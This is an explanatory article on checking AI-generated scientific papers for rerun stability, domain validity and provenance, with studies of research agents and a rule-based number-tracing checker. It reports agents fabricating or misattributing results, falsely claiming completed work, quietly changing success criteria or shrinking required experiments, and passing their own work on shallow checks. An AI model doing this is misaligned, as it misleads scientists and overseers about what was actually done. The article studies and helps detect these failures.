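# Testing AI-generated scientific results: rerun stability, domain validity and provenance

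## What the three tests ask

An AI research agent is a language model with tools that works largely on its own to plan research, search the literature, write code, run experiments, analyse the output and write a paper. King (2026), in *The Past and Future of AI Scientists*, distinguishes such agents from assistants, which help a scientist with single tasks under close direction, and from self-driving laboratories, which choose and perform physical experiments within a fixed domain. King traces the modern idea of a machine that does science to Adam, a robot that tested competing hypotheses about yeast genes in the 2000s by selecting experiments that would distinguish between them. He traces self-driving laboratories to a later robot, Eve, which screened compounds in the early stages of drug discovery. The agents that write papers have mostly worked on machine learning, where an experiment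 is a program.

The AI Scientist, which Sakana AI released in August 2024, was the first of these systems to cover the whole path from idea to manuscript. *A Survey of AI Scientists* (Tie, Zhou and Sun, 2025) counts it as the first fully autonomous loop for generating papers. *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) describes the system in *Nature*. Three of its papers were submitted to a workshop at ICLR, a leading machine learning conference. According to the news summary *AI Scientist Passes Workshop Review*, one scored above the acceptance threshold, but none met the standard of the main conference.

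*The Agentic Scientist* (Lange, Grillotti and colleagues, 2026) describes a far more elaborate procedure, used in Sakana AI's newest system, from October 2026. A researcher supplies a brief, which one agent turns into an experimental design and another into working evaluation programs. Parallel workers then run research cycles. In each, one agent only writes down a falsifiable hypothesis and success criteria, and a second agent runs the experiment. Other agents compare the winning program with versions that each lack one of its new components. A writing agent drafts the paper and a map from claims to sources, and an independent audit agent looks for conflicts between the text and the data. Working autonomously, the system produced an optimisation method that matched or beat a standard one, CMA-ES, on 5 of 7 unfamiliar control tasks. With human help, a development version produced a paper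 that was accepted by ALIFE 2026, a conference on artificial life.

As papers become easier to produce, the work shifts to judging them. Google DeepMind's *Conjecture Machines* (2026) puts validating AI-generated ideas first among the questions that research agents raise for policymakers and science funders.

### Runs and what they leave behind

A run is one complete attempt by an agent at a research task, from the instructions to the final report. The run record is everything the run leaves behind: code, data, configuration, logs, raw outputs and the list of what the agent tried. The list matters more for agents than for people because an agent can try a hundred variants overnight and report only one.

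The US National Academies' *Reproducibility and Replicability in Science* (2019) contains a similar list for computational work in general. Researchers should share the input data, the methods (ideally in a form that a computer can execute), the intermediate results of any step that can't be repeated exactly, and details of the hardware and software. *K-Dense BYOK* (2026) presents an open-source research assistant that records, for each action, the tool, its inputs, the time, the run, the model in use, and the files read and written. For files up to 512 MB, it also records a fingerprint, a short code computed from the contents, so that later changes can be detected. The application writes this record, not the agent, which is a sensible precaution because an agent that misreports its results could misreport its log too. Some projects also publish their records. *Letting AI Formulate the Research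 Question* (2026), for example, comes with the plans, event logs, claims, reviews and code behind five papers that an agent wrote.

A seed is the number that starts a program's random choices. For example, training a neural network usually begins from random weights. A researcher can reuse the seed to get the same weights again or change it to get different ones.

### The tests and where their names come from

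Rerun stability is how consistent a result is when someone repeats the code, the experiment or the whole run. How much stability is enough depends on the claim. If a method scores 81% and repetitions give anything from 80% to 82%, the result is stable enough to support a claim of "about 80%" but not a claim that the method is half a point better than its rival.

A result has domain validity if its method and conclusion meet the field's own standards of evidence. Mathematicians want a proof, economists want a defensible argument that one thing caused another, and machine learning researchers want a score on data that was not used to develop the model. *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) reports two failures. Two researchers reviewed agents' attempts to answer questions from the researchers' own papers and rejected both, with scores of 2 and 1 out of 6. In one attempt, the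 agent tried a few signals from inside a model, found that they did not work, and concluded that no internal signal could. The reviewer called this a "proof by example" fallacy. Repeating the experiments would not have exposed the error, because the conclusion did not follow from them.

Provenance is the recorded path from a claim back to the data, code, run or publication it came from. To test it, a checker picks a number or statement in the paper and follows the path. The path may lead to something that supports the claim, lead to something that doesn't, or break off.

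The three terms appear together in *AutoResearch AI*, a May 2026 survey of research automation. It sorts systems into five levels, from L0, where people do everything, to L4, where an AI system carries out research from end to end and routine progress no longer depends on people. The AI Scientist is at L2, where the software does the work and people verify it. According to the survey, current systems "remain far from this standard" of L4 when judged on rerun stability, domain validity and provenance, as well as on accountable rejection of weak directions and real scientific usefulness.

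That assessment is slightly out of date. The three works cited for it date from 2025 and January 2026, before the system of Lange and colleagues. They also predate *ScientistTwo* (Nam, Yoon and colleagues, 2026), which in September presented a system that improved on the best published human method in 86 of 107 research problems. The survey's vocabulary for judging results is less dated than its description of the field.

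That vocabulary has five dimensions of scientific quality:

- Novelty: whether the work advances understanding beyond recombining what is already in the literature.
- Validity: whether the whole chain from question through method and execution to conclusion holds.
- Impact: whether the work matters beyond the completed task, for instance because other scientists go on to use it.
- Reliability: whether the workflow behaves consistently enough to serve as a research instrument.
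- Provenance: whether claims, data, intermediate files and human interventions remain traceable afterwards.

The survey treats all five dimensions as necessary, and its central warning is against "authority borrowing", presenting strength on one dimension as if it implied strength on the others. It would be easy to do this with ScientistTwo. Nam and colleagues report that an AI reviewer gave its papers higher average scores than papers accepted at two top conferences. The scores are evidence of how the manuscripts fare with that reviewer, but they do not establish where any particular number in them came from or whether a second run would reach the same finding.

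Of the three tests, only provenance is a separate dimension in the survey. Rerun stability is one part of reliability, along with sensitivity to prompts and seeds, robustness when tools malfunction, and the ability to detect and recover from failure. Domain validity has no separate definition. The closest match is the validity dimension, read together with the survey's long account of how evidence differs between fields such as chemistry and clinical medicine. The survey is not fully consistent, because its closing discussion widens "reliability" to include scientifically valid output. The narrower sense is more useful because results can be stable and wrong. The three tests don't cover novelty or impact, so a result can pass all of them without being new.

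### Three things that "rerun" can mean

Scientists were using the terms "reproducibility" and "replicability" long before research agents existed. The National Academies found that disciplines used them in different and sometimes contradictory ways, and defined each term. Reproducibility means obtaining consistent results from the same data, code, methods and conditions of analysis. Replicability means obtaining consistent results across studies that address the same question but each collect their own data. Rerunning the same analysis on the same data should in many cases produce exactly the same figures, but a careful, correct study may still fail to replicate because nature varies and measurements are uncertain.

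With agents, "rerun" can refer to three different procedures, and reports of a "reproducible" result often leave open which one took place.

| What someone repeats | What stays fixed | What can vary | What a different answer may indicate |
|---|---|---|---|
| The saved code | Data, code, settings, seed | Details of hardware and software | An incomplete run record, or a computation that depends on the machine |
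| The experiment, with new seeds | Data, code, settings | The program's random choices | An effect no larger than the noise |
| The whole run, from the original question | The question and instructions, usually the data | Method, code, exclusions, interpretation | A question that leaves room for several answers, or an erratic agent |

Rerunning the saved code tests reproducibility as the National Academies define it. Changing the seed goes slightly further because it deliberately changes one condition of the analysis, so the expected result is a range of values. Giving the agent the whole question again tests neither reproducibility, because the agent writes new code, nor replicability, because it normally uses the same data. It is most like giving the same dataset to a second human analyst. Replication with new data belongs under domain validity because fields differ in when they require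 it.

A repetition can also fail because whoever ran it made a mistake. *RECLAIM* (2026) measured how often AI agents could reproduce the claims of machine learning papers. The strongest agent in the study, DeepSeek-V4-Flash, succeeded on 41% of papers that came with code, data and trained models, 27% where it first had to train the model, and 12% where there was no code. The researchers had verified that the first group came with everything needed, but every agent still failed on most of those papers. A small set of agent mistakes accounted for most failures. A mismatch is therefore a reason to investigate before treating a claim as refuted.

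### Why passing one test does not settle the others

Three invented cases show how the tests come apart.

In the first, an agent trains a program to recognise skin cancer in photographs. The dataset holds several pictures of each patient, and the agent divides the pictures at random into a training set and a test set, so most patients end up in both. The program scores 94%. Rerunning the saved code gives 94% again, new seeds give between 93% and 95%, and fresh runs of the agent also divide the pictures at random and reach the same result. Every figure in the paper can be traced to a log file. The result is stable and traceable but wrong, because the program scores only 70% on new patients. It had partly learned to recognise individual people's skin. This is an example of data leakage, in which information from the test data reaches the program before the test.

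Repetition cannot help here because, as the National Academies point out, rerunning code that contains an unnoticed error may return the same wrong result. Tracing can miss flaws too. *Beyond the Text* (2026), which introduces a tool for checking papers against their code, cautions that a repository can agree with its paper and still rest on flawed assumptions or an unsuitable design. Even a broader audit could miss the leak. *ScientistOne* (2026) sets out four checks: rerunning the solution to confirm its score, looking for code that breaks the rules of the task, verifying the references, and comparing the method section with the code. The skin cancer paper could pass all four if the task's official evaluation used the same random division.

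In the second case, twenty runs of an agent try to prove the same open conjecture. Nineteen produce no proof or a flawed one. The twentieth produces a proof, and a proof-checking program accepts every step. The process is very unstable, with a success rate of 5%, but the theorem is true however many runs prove it. The low rate matters to whoever pays for the runs. In a real parallel, *Infinity Machine* (2026), on a self-improving research agent, acknowledges in its reproducibility statement that rerunning a session will produce different proposals. Anyone can still check the published solutions, because each comes with the program that verifies it.

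The lesson does not apply to results that lack such a check. Suppose the twenty runs were instead independent trials of a drug that does nothing, each with the usual 5% risk of a false alarm. By chance alone, one trial on average would show an effect, and the probability of at least one false alarm would be 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%. A paper that reported only the successful trial would mislead its readers. Whether instability counts against a result depends on what else supports it, and readers can tell that there were twenty attempts only if the run record lists them.

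The third case concerns an agent that discovers a faster way to train a certain kind of model. The saving is real. It stays between 31% and 35% with new seeds, it appears again in fresh runs, and other laboratories confirm it on their own data. The paper gives the saving as 34.7%, but no log, table or script in the run record contains or produces that figure. Perhaps the agent averaged some runs and deleted them, copied the number from another experiment, or made it up. The finding still holds, but nobody can correct the figure or safely use it in a calculation, and the paper's other numbers now need checking too. Outsiders can investigate such a case only if they have the files. *Beyond fabrication* (2026), on misattributed numbers in agents' papers, draws attention to a benchmark that releases the full file system of every run, so readers can directly examine where each reported number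 came from.

### Cheapest first

A result needs all three tests because none can replace another. The practical order is provenance, then rerun stability, then domain validity.

The main reason is that the tests require different amounts of time and resources. Tracing a claim takes the paper and the run record. In *PaperAnchor* (2026), a model reviewed its own drafts, tagged the numbers it had added or changed, and wrote a recipe for recomputing each one. The main pass took 33 minutes for 40 drafts. Such a quick check is useful even when most numbers are right. Two AI auditors separately used the raw data to check a random sample of 300 numbers, and agreed that about 4% were wrong. Rerunning takes more resources, with the least needed to rerun saved code, more to repeat experiments with new seeds, and the most for whole new runs. Domain validity usually comes last because it needs people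 who know the field, and sometimes a laboratory or a clinic. *AutoResearch AI* lists cost, latency and scarcity as the limits of expert validation.

The order also avoids wasted effort, because the later tests depend on what the earlier ones establish. If a reported score came from a different experiment, rerunning the experiment named in the paper will produce a mismatch that doesn't measure stability. If the method section describes something the agent never ran, a specialist who reviews it is judging an experiment that did not happen.

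In some fields, checking whether a result is correct takes less effort than tracing how it was produced. *Closing the Loop in AI-Driven Biomedical Discovery* (Zitnik, 2026) contrasts biomedicine, where each test is slow, expensive and only partly informative, with mathematics and program search, where checking a candidate solution takes almost no time or money. If a computer can check a proof, researchers should run that check before they spend time on how the agent arrived at the proof.

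## Checking that the paper describes the work that was done

The provenance test starts with a coarse check of whether the paper's experiments took place and whether the code does what the method section describes. If the paper fails, there is little point in tracing its individual numbers. The check requires more patience than expertise, and most papers by AI agents failed it in a large study from October 2026.

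### What to collect

A checker should gather the run record before judging anything, because it is easy to excuse a missing file after reading a persuasive paper. The record should contain:

- The paper and the instructions that the agent received.
- The code, with the settings for each experiment and the versions of the software it depends on.
- The data, or an exact reference to it, and the way the agent divided it for training and testing.
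- The raw outputs, before any averaging or rounding.
- A log for every experiment and every seed, including those that crashed.
- A plan, dated before the results, that names the experiments, the measurements and what would count as success.
- A list of everything the agent tried, with the reason for dropping whatever the paper leaves out.

The last two items, which show how much searching preceded a result, are hard to get. Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026), in *Into the Unknown*, had AI agents write follow-ups to scientific papers and required supporting files with each one, such as a dated plan, training logs for each seed and a record of attempted work. The agents knew the requirements from the start, but 128 of their 135 submissions had inadequate files or records.

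A project's version history can help date the plan. In one of these runs, by Claude Opus 4.8, the history dates the plan to July 21, 2026 and the first full-scale results to July 24. This evidence is useful but not conclusive, since anyone who controls a version history can also set its dates. A time stamp that the agent cannot alter is safer.

The date matters most when results disappoint. In another run, Claude Fable 5 was looking for a more efficient way to train a chemistry model and had set a cap on how much noisier its estimates could become. When the measurements exceeded the cap, the agent changed the conventions for calculating them but still described all its criteria as fixed in advance. Someone reading only the paper could not have detected the change.

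### Matching the paper to the code and logs

With the record in hand, the check has three steps:

1. List every experiment that appears in the paper or the plan, one per line, with its dataset, settings and number of seeds.
2. For each line, find the code that would run the experiment and a log showing that it did run, with the same settings.
3. Compare the method section with that code, especially the parts that load the data, carry out the new method and calculate the score.

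The list of experiments to check must come from the paper and the plan, because the code and the results folder show only what the agent got round to. In one run, Claude Fable 5 was asked to improve a quantum algorithm by replacing its kernel, a mathematical function that affects how fast the algorithm's need for computing resources grows. The agent planned eight experiments, testing four families of kernel with a setting called n_k at 6 and at 7. The program it then wrote to launch its experiments included these families only at n_k = 7, so a list based on that program would have left out the four at n_k = 6.

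Several hundred steps later, the agent wrote a completion checker that took its list of expected experiments from the launcher. The checker compared the finished runs with the scheduled ones, found 41 of each, and reported "missing outputs: none". The agent relied on this result in its later reviews and finally declared that no experiments were outstanding. All 41 runs were real, but four planned experiments had never been scheduled. A checker that took its list from the plan would have shown that they were missing. Lee and colleagues found no sign that the agent had decided to drop the four experiments. It seems to have left them out of the launcher by accident.

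In the second step, finding code but no log suggests that the experiment never ran or that someone lost the log. If there is a log but no code, nobody can repeat the result. It also helps to check each log against the paper, because a log that matches nothing there may come from an attempt that the agent did not report.

Opening the files also matters, because a file can exist but contain nothing useful. In a plasma physics project, Claude Fable 5 counted how many of 136 simulated conditions would change category under a simpler theory, and got zero. It then found that the columns it was comparing were empty. After the repair, the count was 107.

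The third step takes the longest but finds the most serious problems. *FabScore* (Chen, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) describes a paper that reported a success rate of 85.5%, plus or minus 4.5. According to the paper's method section, this was the share of attempts in which the system reached its goal within a step limit. In fact, the evaluation script produced the figure by adding random noise to a fixed value of 0.85. The script's log could still have matched the paper, so comparing the two might not have revealed the problem.

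Other mismatches don't show up when a paper's numbers are compared with the logs. Claude Opus 4.8 had to reproduce nine known frequencies of a quantum system, each with a relative error of at most 5%. Its code divided every error by the size of the largest frequency instead of the one in question, which gave a worst error of 1.73%. One frequency had come out as 0.234 instead of 0.25, a relative error of 6.4%, which is above the limit. The agent later audited its paper by comparing the reported numbers with the logs, but both gave 1.73%, so the problem was visible only in the formula.

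### Nine agents on fifteen open problems

Lee and colleagues applied this kind of check on a large scale. They worked with ten scientists, most of them current or former staff of US Department of Energy national laboratories. The scientists proposed follow-ups to 15 of their own papers, in quantum computing, plasma physics, computational chemistry, materials science and related fields. As far as the scientists knew, nobody had published these follow-ups. About half of the problems were exploratory, such as finding where a theory stops working, and had no single score to improve.

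The scientists also said what a successful follow-up would have to achieve. An AI model turned their answers into task descriptions and marking schemes, and the scientists made 112 edits to these. Every agent received the original paper, its code and data, and all the conditions the agent had to meet. The agents had internet access, substantial computing power and no time limit. When an agent stopped, the researchers relaunched it to review its own work, for up to five rounds.

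The marking schemes consist of many small questions, grouped under three conditions:

- Integrity: the submission contains no fabricated or unverifiable claims. For instance, numbers in the paper must trace to an entry in the logs.
- Completeness: the submission includes everything needed to grade it.
- Sufficiency: the work meets the scientist's criteria for success.

For each condition k, the score is the fraction of questions passed:

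pₖ = questions passed under condition k ÷ all questions under condition k

A submission passes condition k only if pₖ = 1, and it is valid only if it passes all three conditions. An agent's final score is the share of its 15 submissions that are valid. GPT-6-Astra, which was also one of the nine agents, graded each submission four times. A question counted as passed only if at least three of the four gradings passed it.

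None of the 135 submissions was valid, and 114 failed the integrity condition. Only one paper, by GPT-6-Astra, was complete, and it also passed on integrity. No paper met the sufficiency condition. The table gives the number of papers, out of 15 per agent, that passed under the strict rule and under a milder one that requires a paper to pass 90% of the questions.

| Agent | Integrity questions passed | Integrity, strict | Integrity, 90% rule | Completeness, 90% rule | Sufficiency, 90% rule |
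|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6-Astra | 97.8% | 11 | 13 | 8 | 4 |
| GPT-5.6-Sol | 88.7% | 6 | 9 | 1 | 3 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 90.4% | 4 | 9 | 4 | 3 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 66.5% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 2 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 65.3% | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro | 64.7% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Claude Opus 5 | 59.5% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Kimi K3 | 57.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| GLM-5.3 | 54.4% | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

The number of papers that passed on integrity rose sharply between successive models, from zero for Claude Opus 5 to four for Opus 5.5, and from six for GPT-5.6-Sol to eleven for GPT-6-Astra. A claim about the integrity of papers by "AI agents" therefore means little unless it names the model.

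The most common integrity failure was a mismatch between the paper and its code, which affected 90 submissions. Reported numbers contradicted the evidence in 85 submissions. The agents did not necessarily invent these numbers, since most unsupported numbers in agents' papers turn out to be misattributed. False claims of completed work appeared in 68 submissions. Less often, agents used test data during development (23), drew misleading comparisons or conclusions (21) or misreported the results of the method they were trying to beat (15). Only two submissions presented hard-coded values as computed results.

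A submission could fall into several categories. GPT-6-Astra had no submissions in the two largest categories, but the breakdown is incomplete because it has only two entries for that agent's four failing papers.

How long an agent ran was a poor guide to the quality of its paper. On the same problem, agents that ran for longer tended to pass fewer integrity questions (Somers' D, a measure of rank agreement from −1 to 1, was −0.31), mostly because the slowest agents were also among the weakest. Within a single agent's 15 runs, the association between running time and questions passed was close to zero.

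### How much depends on the strict rule

A rule that fails a paper for one failed question can make small differences in quality look large. Suppose a marking scheme had 20 integrity questions and an agent had a 98% chance of passing each one independently. About 67% of its papers would pass all 20. With a 90% chance per question, only 12% would. GPT-6-Astra passed about 98% of the integrity questions, and 73% of its papers met the condition. Claude Opus 5.5 passed about 90% of the questions, and 27% of its papers met the condition. Under the milder rule, Opus 5.5 looks much closer to Astra, with 9 papers to Astra's 13.

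Under the milder rule, GPT-5.6-Sol also goes from 6 passing papers to 9. But integrity failures fall only from 114 to 104, and the six agents that had no passing papers still have none. These agents failed between a third and almost half of the integrity questions, so occasional slips cannot explain their results.

The strict rule affects the other two conditions more. With a 90% threshold, 15 submissions are complete instead of one, and 12 meet the scientists' criteria instead of none, so the headline result of zero valid papers is less informative than the integrity count. Lee and colleagues don't report how many papers would pass all three conditions at 90%. There is also no human pass rate for comparison, because the problems were meant to be ones nobody had yet done.

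Strictness is easiest to defend for integrity, because a single false claim can mislead readers about the main result. Failures of completeness vary much more in importance. Two of the runs the researchers examined closely fell short because the paper did not present its full method before the results, which is a matter of layout. In a third, the agent could not have produced a complete submission, because its workspace lacked the calibration data the task required and the rules forbade it to generate a replacement.

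The word "integrity" may also suggest more than the test can establish. A paper fails if its code calculates something other than what the text describes, whether the cause is deception, carelessness or a bug. The cause makes little difference to a reader who wants to use the result, but it matters when judging whether these models are honest, and the counts do not distinguish between these causes.

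The scientists' reviews give the grading some support. They read anonymous papers by three of the agents, and the automated judge's grading agreed with all 41 of their criticisms about whether a paper had met its goal. This supports the low sufficiency scores more directly than the count of 114 does, because the scientists were assessing papers rather than auditing logs. The judge graded 52 submissions four times each and gave the same integrity verdict every time for 86.5% of them, so some borderline papers could have received a different integrity verdict.

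### Why the agents' own checks missed the problems

The agents checked their work, often many times. To find out why this did not help, Lee and colleagues examined the records of 64 runs for three behaviours they had defined beforehand. An AI model proposed instances, and three of the researchers judged each one separately. They agreed at once on 156 of the 192 verdicts and settled the others by discussion. The runs came from seven of the agents and did not include GPT-6-Astra or Claude Opus 5.5, the two newest models in the study, so the findings may not hold for them.

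The most common behaviour was lenient self-verification, which occurred in 58 of the 64 runs. An agent took a limited check as proof of something broader, as with the 41 completed runs. Claude Opus 4.8, for example, declared that it had verified a chemistry paper "end to end" after checking that the document compiled without errors, no placeholder text remained and the section headings were in order. Hundreds of steps later, it found that a table listed only 17 of the 27 features that its method used. Checks for formatting and missing files are easy to automate, so an agent can pass many of them without testing whether the paper is true.

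In 34 runs the researchers found insufficient backtracking, where an agent recognised that it had missed a requirement but documented the shortfall or accepted a weaker result instead of trying again. In one case, GPT-5.6-Sol developed a method for modelling the forces between atoms that did better than the existing one on one split of the data but worse when fitted to all of it. The method also missed its target for using less data and did worse on three further materials. After substantial attempts to improve it, the agent acknowledged these results and based the paper on them. It did not complete the assignment, but it reported this openly, and a human scientist who did the same might have written a respectable negative result.

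In the third behaviour, which the researchers call self-directed scope reduction, an agent replaced the required work with something smaller. This happened in 21 runs. In one, GLM-5.3 was supposed to run an image-processing experiment with 64 filters. It estimated that the full set of runs would take 30 hours, chose 16 filters and smaller images, and later treated the results as fulfilling the requirement. It had no deadline and had not tried the full version. A smaller experiment can be a sensible choice, but it will still have complete code, genuine logs and accurate numbers, so the checker needs to compare its size with the plan.

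GPT-5.6-Sol produced all six runs without lenient self-verification, and it was the only one of the seven agents with any papers that passed on integrity. This is consistent with stricter checking leading to more accurate papers. But one agent is weak evidence, and GPT-5.6-Sol may just be better at both checking its work and reporting it accurately.

### Earlier systems and other samples

Agents of 2024 and early 2025 failed in cruder ways. *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research* (Beel, Kan and Baumgart, February 2025) reports an independent test of The AI Scientist running on GPT-4o. Coding errors stopped 5 of the 12 proposed experiments. Several manuscripts contained invented numbers, and some still had placeholder text such as "Conclusions Here". One experiment was meant to save energy, but its manuscript presented a gain in accuracy from a version that used more computing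 resources. The researchers called for standard research logs for AI-generated work, and the record that agents had to submit in *Into the Unknown* is close to what they wanted.

Three months later, Chen, Xiong and colleagues (2025), in *MLR-Bench*, reported that coding agents produced fabricated or invalid experimental results in about 80% of cases. The figure comes from ten tasks given to Claude Code, a coding agent then running on Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In eight of them, the reported results rested on synthetic or placeholder data. The execution records showed that this often happened after a program crashed or a software package would not install. The agent generated plausible results instead of reporting the failure, even when its instructions explicitly told it not to fabricate results.

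Human reviewers caught some of these cases from the text alone. One noticed that the paper reported a score of 0.65 for random sampling, which should have scored close to 0.5. An AI judge with access to the code and logs found more cases.

Completely invented results like this seem to have become much rarer, since only 2 of the 135 submissions to *Into the Unknown* presented hard-coded values as results. The comparison is rough because the two studies used different tasks and definitions. The typical problem in 2026 was a real experiment that differed from its description, and this is harder to spot without the run record.

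*FabScore* automates the matching procedure. A coding agent extracts each numerical result and figure label from a paper as a separate claim, looks for contradictions in the code and existing logs, and runs the code if these are inconclusive. It then classifies the claim as verified, as unverifiable (because the code is missing or the evidence insufficient), or as a fabrication in the data, the experiment or the result. "Fabrication" here covers any mismatch, including an honest programming error.

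Chen, Zhao and colleagues applied the tool to 6,978 claims in 144 AI-generated papers. It verified 50.0% of the claims, could not settle 28.8% and found mismatches in the remaining 21.2%. Most of the mismatches, 16.8% of all claims, were between the described experiment and the code. In almost half of those, simulated or hard-coded values replaced part of the experiment, and in about a quarter the code calculated a formula or score incorrectly.

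The share of papers with at least one mismatch varied widely by source:

| Source | Papers checked | Papers with a mismatch |
|---|---|---|
| The AI Scientist (2024) | 30 | 43.3% |
| MLR-Agent, the system built for *MLR-Bench* (2025) | 30 | 50.0% |
| Agents4Science 2025, accepted papers | 27 | 59.3% |
| Agents4Science 2025, rejected papers | 27 | 81.5% |
| FARS (2026) | 30 | 10.0% |

Agents4Science was a conference for papers with an AI system as the main author. People helped produce the submissions, but their involvement did not guarantee accuracy.

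These percentages are probably too low. Human experts examined 144 of the mismatches that the tool had flagged in 30 papers and confirmed 142, so it raised few false alarms. Nobody measured how many mismatches it missed, but the number is almost certainly large. When the researchers tried a different coding agent on the same 30 papers, the experts confirmed 270 of its 337 findings. The researchers chose the first agent because they cared most about avoiding false accusations.

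FARS, the newest system in the comparison, also looks worse in a larger sample. *FARS* (2026) reports a human review of 140 of the system's papers that included an integrity audit. The audit flagged problems in 39 papers (27.9%), mostly among those with the lowest ratings. A third of the papers had only one reviewer, and the two studies did not look for exactly the same things, so neither figure is the true rate. Both are well below the figures for most of the earlier systems.

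Reviewers who see only the text have little chance of finding such mismatches. In the Agents4Science papers, *FabScore* flagged 1,027 claims, and the conference's AI reviewers had raised concerns about 142 of them. The reviewers mostly noticed contradictions within a paper. Only about 4% of the reviews that caught a flagged claim did so by comparing the text with the code.

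## Tracing each reported number to the run that produced it

A paper can describe its experiments accurately and still report the wrong numbers. If the coarse check shows that the experiments took place, the next step is to trace the paper's important numbers to the runs that produced them.

### Provenance as a graph

Provenance is easiest to picture as a graph, a set of points with arrows between them. PROV, a standard that the World Wide Web Consortium (W3C) published in 2013, has three kinds of point. An entity is a thing, such as a dataset, a file or a table. An activity, such as running a script, happens over time and uses or creates entities. An agent is the person, organisation or piece of software responsible for an activity. The arrows record relationships, such as a run using a dataset or a file coming from a run. They point from a result towards its origins, so a checker can start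 at a claim and work backwards.

Suppose an AI agent trains an image encoder with five different seeds, and a table in its paper gives the mean accuracy as 0.81. In this invented case, the complete chain for that table cell has six links:

1. Raw data: a file of 1,000 labelled test images.
2. Script: a particular version of the program that measures accuracy on those images.
3. Run: five executions of the script, one per seed, with accuracies of 0.781, 0.792, 0.803, 0.808 and 0.872.
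4. Output file: a summary in which a second script has saved the mean, 0.8112, under the name "encoder mean accuracy".
5. Rounding: 0.8112 becomes 0.81 in the table.
6. Sentence: the text describes 0.81 as the mean accuracy over five seeds.

In PROV's terms, the data, scripts, output file, table cell and sentence are entities. Running the scripts and writing the paper are activities, and the AI agent is responsible for them. The chain can break at any link, but the links from output file to table cell and from table cell to sentence are especially weak when a language model types the number instead of having a program insert it.

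### Fabricated and misattributed numbers

If the paper gave the mean as 0.87, the number would be misattributed, because 0.87 is the run's result for its best seed. If the paper gave 0.93, which no step of the run produced, the number would be fabricated. A misattributed number can usually be corrected from the files, but a fabricated one is a reason to doubt that the experiment took place.

The audit in *ScientistOne* found a misattributed score in a paper by the second version of The AI Scientist. The paper reported a score of 25.39, but the solution it presented had scored 22.79. The higher figure came from an experiment that tested the method with one component removed. The model that wrote the paper had received summaries of every stage of the project and took the number from the wrong summary.

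In *Beyond fabrication*, published in October 2026, Mosab Alfaqeeh and colleagues tried to measure how common this is. They took 256 numbers from 18 of the papers that agents wrote for *Into the Unknown* and compared each one by hand with the agent's files. Of these, 45 were settings or extraction errors rather than results. Of the remaining 211 numbers, 158 were traceable, 47 existed in the files only for a different experiment, metric, run or statistic, and 6 had no source in the files.

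So 47 of the 53 unsupported numbers, or 89%, came from the wrong source. The sample deliberately included many numbers that an automatic checker had verified. After correcting for this, the researchers put the share at 81%, or about four in five. The mistakes fall into recognisable patterns:

| What went wrong | What the paper reported | What the files contained |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong statistic | An error of 0.045 for the proposed encoder | A standard deviation of 0.0453 from a different experiment |
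| Wrong method | A fidelity of 0.9992 for the proposed method | That fidelity for the baseline |
| Wrong averaging | A mean error over three seeds | The error for a single seed |
| Wrong condition | An error of 0.144 for a control that used raw input | An error of 0.1437 for a version with a learned encoder |
| Setting instead of result | A result of 0.1000 for an encoder | A configuration value |

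Some of the six numbers with no source came from earlier literature, and others seem to come from calculations that the agent made while writing and never saved, so the six were not necessarily fabricated.

The 81% figure also needs some caution because an invented number can match something in the files by chance. When the researchers tested deliberately wrong values, 88% of them also matched a stored value. In the labelled sample, a multiplier of 1.57 matched only a timer that read 1.57 seconds, which was probably a coincidence. The count alone therefore can't show that agents rarely invent numbers. The better evidence is that only a few matches were to unrelated lines like the timer, while the others were to results that a careless writer could easily confuse with the right one.

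The labels look fairly reliable. Two members of the team separately labelled 48 numbers and agreed on 45. When one of them relabelled 20 earlier numbers without seeing the original labels, five labels changed, all towards "wrong source". If anything, the study may have counted too many numbers as traceable.

### Why finding the number in the files is not enough

The obvious automatic test, searching the agent's files for the reported value, accepted 87% and 95% of the unsupported numbers in the two samples that Alfaqeeh and colleagues labelled. Misattributed numbers pass because they are, by definition, in the files. Others pass by chance because a project can contain hundreds of thousands of values; the 0.1000 in the table above had 24 matches.

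A search also flags correct numbers, because agents often calculate something new from the raw data while they write, and the result may not be in any file. In the experiments for *PaperAnchor*, more than 8 in 10 of the numbers that a search flagged came from correct new analyses, and fewer than 1 in 10 were errors.

*Beyond fabrication* presents a checker that asks whether a stored value belongs to the result that the paper describes. It uses fixed rules and no AI model:

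1. Collect the claims. The checker extracts every number with a decimal point, a percent sign or an exponent, along with the words around it. For a table cell, it uses the row label, column heading and caption.
2. Collect candidate sources. It indexes the values in result files and logs, with the words that identify each one, such as a column heading or file name. It ignores the paper, the code and written notes, because a number there does not show that an experiment produced it.
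3. Match the values. A stored value is a candidate if it rounds to the number in the paper. For example, 0.87487 is a candidate for 0.8749.
4. Score the context. The checker compares the set of words around the claim, C, with the set of words attached to the candidate, E:

   score = |C ∩ E| ÷ √(|C ∪ E| × |C|)

Here |C ∩ E| is the number of words the two sets share, |C ∪ E| is the number of distinct words in the two sets combined, and |C| is the number of words around the claim. The claim gets the score of its best candidate.
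5. Try nearby decoys. The checker repeats steps 3 and 4 with ten false values, which are 2, 4, 6, 8 or 10 units above or below the reported number in its last decimal place. For 0.4583, the decoys run from 0.4573 to 0.4593.
6. Decide. The checker certifies the number if its score is at least 0.12 and higher than every decoy's score.

The context score and the decoys guard against different mistakes. In the labelled samples, scoring the context raised the share of accepted numbers that were traceable from 77% to 92%. Adding the decoys did not improve this figure, but it cut the acceptance rate for deliberately wrong values from 18.9% to 1.3%.

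### A worked example

Suppose the paper about the image encoder reports a five-seed mean of 0.87, but the files give 0.872 for the best seed and 0.8112 for the mean. A search for the reported number would match the best seed's 0.872, which rounds to 0.87, and the false claim would pass the check.

The checker starts with the same match. For example, the words around the claim might be "encoder", "mean", "test", "accuracy" and "seeds", and the words attached to the best seed's result might be "encoder", "seed5", "results" and "accuracy". The sets share two words and contain seven different words in total, so the score is 2 ÷ √(7 × 5), or about 0.34, well above the threshold of 0.12.

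However, one of the decoys is 0.81, which is 0.06 lower than the reported 0.87. It matches the stored mean, whose words are "encoder", "mean", "accuracy" and "summary". Three of these are among the six different words around the claim, which gives a score of 3 ÷ √(6 × 5), or about 0.55. This decoy fits the sentence better than the reported number does, so the checker does not certify 0.87.

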